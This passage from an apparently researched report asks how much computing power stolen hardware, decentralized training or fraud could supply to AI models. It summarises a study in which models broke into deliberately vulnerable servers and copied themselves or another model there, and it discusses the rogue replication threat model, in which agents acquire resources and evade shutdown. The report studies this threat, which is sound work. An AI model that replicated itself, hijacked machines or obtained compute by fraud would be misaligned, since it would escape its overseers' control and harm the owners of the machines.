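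When the researchers slowed the data-centre network from 45 Gbit/s to 20 Mbit/s, total output fell from 104 tokens a second to about 38. They raised it to 67 by compressing the data and letting the GPUs compute while earlier results were still in transit, so a network more than 2,000 times slower reduced output by only about a third. But the GPUs were answering 32 requests at once, so each answer grew by about two tokens a second. Chen and colleagues recommend such systems for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

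The number of machines matters too, because every link adds a delay. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this delay can exceed the computing time for each step. It proposes having a small model guess several tokens ahead, so that the large model can check them all in one pass through the network. An adaptive version of this method was 15–20% faster than a simpler one.

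A gain of that size wouldn't make 105 office PCs a practical way to run Kimi K3. If each link added 20 milliseconds, the delays alone would total about two seconds per token, or 35 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. The PCs could work on many answers in parallel, but an AI agent that needs one answer before its next step would still have to wait.

Losing machines would be an even bigger problem. If infections lasted four days on average, as the Vollgar figures suggest, a group of 105 PCs would lose about 26 a day, or more than one an hour. Each loss would stop the model until another PC had loaded the missing layers. Downloading 16 GB takes over 20 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. Keeping spare copies of every part would avoid the wait but require many more machines. A mining botnet that lost one of 105 equal PCs would lose less than 1% of its output.

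### Training over the internet

Machines that train a model together have to keep their copies of its weights in sync, which takes far more communication than inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years with the simplest method and a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

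Researchers have greatly reduced this communication by letting machines train separately for a while and then exchange compressed updates. The method makes training less effective as more participants join, and going from one to eight has about the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

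Two projects completed large training runs of this kind in 2026:

| | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.6 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 500 billion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Participants at one time | About 60, plus the organisers' machines | Up to 20 |
| Minimum hardware for each | GPU with 24 GB, 80 GB of other memory | Eight B200 GPUs |
| Efficiency | 63% of a data centre's output per unit of computing power | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time |

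The two efficiency figures measure different things, so they don't show which system wasted less.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the 40-day Pluralis run in *Agora*. Volunteers' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the average stay works out to about three days. That is slightly shorter than the average Vollgar infection, so frequent losses alone wouldn't make training on hijacked machines impossible. When many volunteers left at once, training recovered within a few thousand steps.

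But the run also depended on about 44 machines that the organisers controlled. Only these machines handled the first and last parts of the model, and they combined the updates from everyone else. A new volunteer's machine had to download its part of the model and then spend 500 training steps catching up before it counted fully. Those steps took about seven hours at the run's usual speed. More than 60% of Vollgar infections lasted no more than two days, so many would have spent a large part of their duration catching up.

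The hardware requirements would exclude almost every machine in the older botnets. Besides the GPU and memory, volunteers needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. In smaller tests, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in combining updates. The volunteers also wanted the run to succeed, and many would presumably have fixed a machine that stopped working, whereas the owner of a hijacked machine would try to remove the program.

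A few powerful participants trained Covenant-72B, using about 18 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B, which had far more participants. This comparison uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. The resulting model was broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

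The methods are still improving. *SPICE* (November 2026) has each machine send smaller updates to more of the others, and keeps much of its speed when connections temporarily slow down. But Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest AI models of the time. Covenant-72B is within the range of the runs in that comparison.

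### AI models that copied themselves

An AI system could also hijack the machines itself. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested this on deliberately vulnerable targets (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They told a model to break into another machine, find login details and install a working AI model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered a request.

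| Model carrying out the attack | GPUs needed for the copy | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two H100s | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Two H100s | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
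| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results still indicate how well a stronger model can do the job. Claude Opus 4, released a year before the study, succeeded in only 6% of attempts.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, from there to Finland and then to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three.

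Breaking in was often easier than installing the copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 attempts it didn't refuse, but finished copying itself in only nine. Sending its weights, about 119 GB, would take more than four hours at the home upload speed Epoch AI uses. A self-copying model therefore needs a fast connection as well as a large GPU.

The targets were much easier to break into than a defended network. Each had a single simple flaw and stored its login details where the attacker could reach them. None had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company might use. The researchers also gave the model the target's name and made sure the target had a suitable GPU and enough disk space.

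Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Cryptojackers such as the ComfyUI attacker have already found some, but nobody has published how many of those had a GPU as large as an A100.

### Theft, purchase or fraud

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarise it as concerning autonomous AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent could get computing power by hijacking machines, renting it with money it had earned or stolen, or deceiving a cloud provider into supplying it on credit.

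The mining cases suggest that fraud can supply much more computing power than mining can pay for. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The table shows how many A100s each amount would cover at those prices:

| Case | Dollars per day | A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mining income of PoeLLM, if it mined Monero | $30 to $280 | 1 to 12 |
| Mining income of MyKings, late 2019 | $300 | 6 to 12 |
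| Cloud computing that Parks obtained by fraud | $14,000 | 290 to 580 |

A copy of Qwen3.6-27B might be able to rent one GPU with the income of a whole mining botnet, while a successful fraud could get it hundreds. But Parks obtained his computing power in 2021, and providers might now be more cautious about giving a new customer that many GPUs.

Some people who have debated this threat argue that preventing an AI from making money through crime is hard, but preventing it from renting computers is relatively easy. Others reply that to do that, providers would have to screen everyone who rents an eight-GPU machine. Parks's case supports the second view, since he put off two providers' questions for months.

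Another objection is that the most capable models may be too large for one eight-GPU machine. Kimi K3 is already too large for a node with eight H200s. A rogue copy of such a model would need several machines with a fast connection between them, which are harder to find and easier to notice. It could instead install a smaller model, as Claude and GPT did in the tests, but that model would be less capable than the original.

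Researchers and companies also disagree about how much replication matters. Some sceptics consider it a low bar because most people could rent a server, whereas the more plausible dangers require expert ability. AI companies have also given it less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the relevant capability thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found that success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

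### Is the mining record a ceiling or a floor?

For ordinary PCs and small servers, the computing power achieved in mining is close to the most that any workload could get, because mining is the easiest heavy workload to spread across unreliable machines. Smominru's 526,000 counted hosts mined only as much as 18,750 laptop processors would. Each of those processors can do at most about half a trillion floating-point operations a second, or roughly 9,400 trillion for all of them. In principle, this would be enough to train Pluralis-8B in a little over five months if the processors were kept as busy as the GPUs that trained it. But hardly any of Smominru's machines would have met the entry requirements for that training run, so they would have contributed almost nothing.

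The same figures suggest that the record is a poor guide to what someone who wants computing power for AI could steal. One H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. Ten H100s would match all the processing power that Smominru used for mining, and about 50 would match the power behind all the malware wallets that Unit 42 checked in 2018. An intruder could get that many from a few well-equipped nodes.

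Cryptojackers have had little reason to look for machines with GPUs like the A100, because mining on a GPU earns much less than the GPU costs to rent. A thief who wanted to run AI models would value an A100 at up to $48 a day, so they might work harder to find one and keep it. This theft wouldn't show up in Monero payments, which are the best evidence on stolen computing power.

A small share of the world's AI hardware would exceed the computing power of any operation in the mining record. Epoch AI put the total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. If thieves controlled one in 10,000 of these, they would have more than 30 times the computing power behind the wallets Unit 42 studied. Nobody has measured the share thieves actually control, and it may be much lower. Owners have good reason to watch hardware this expensive, and even the large cluster in the ShadowRay campaign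 probably consisted mostly of ordinary servers.

Even a thief who wants AI output may never look for GPUs, because stolen AI accounts take less work to use. Better evidence of what hijacked hardware could supply would have to come from records of the victims' GPUs, such as the entries in the ComfyUI attacker's control panel.
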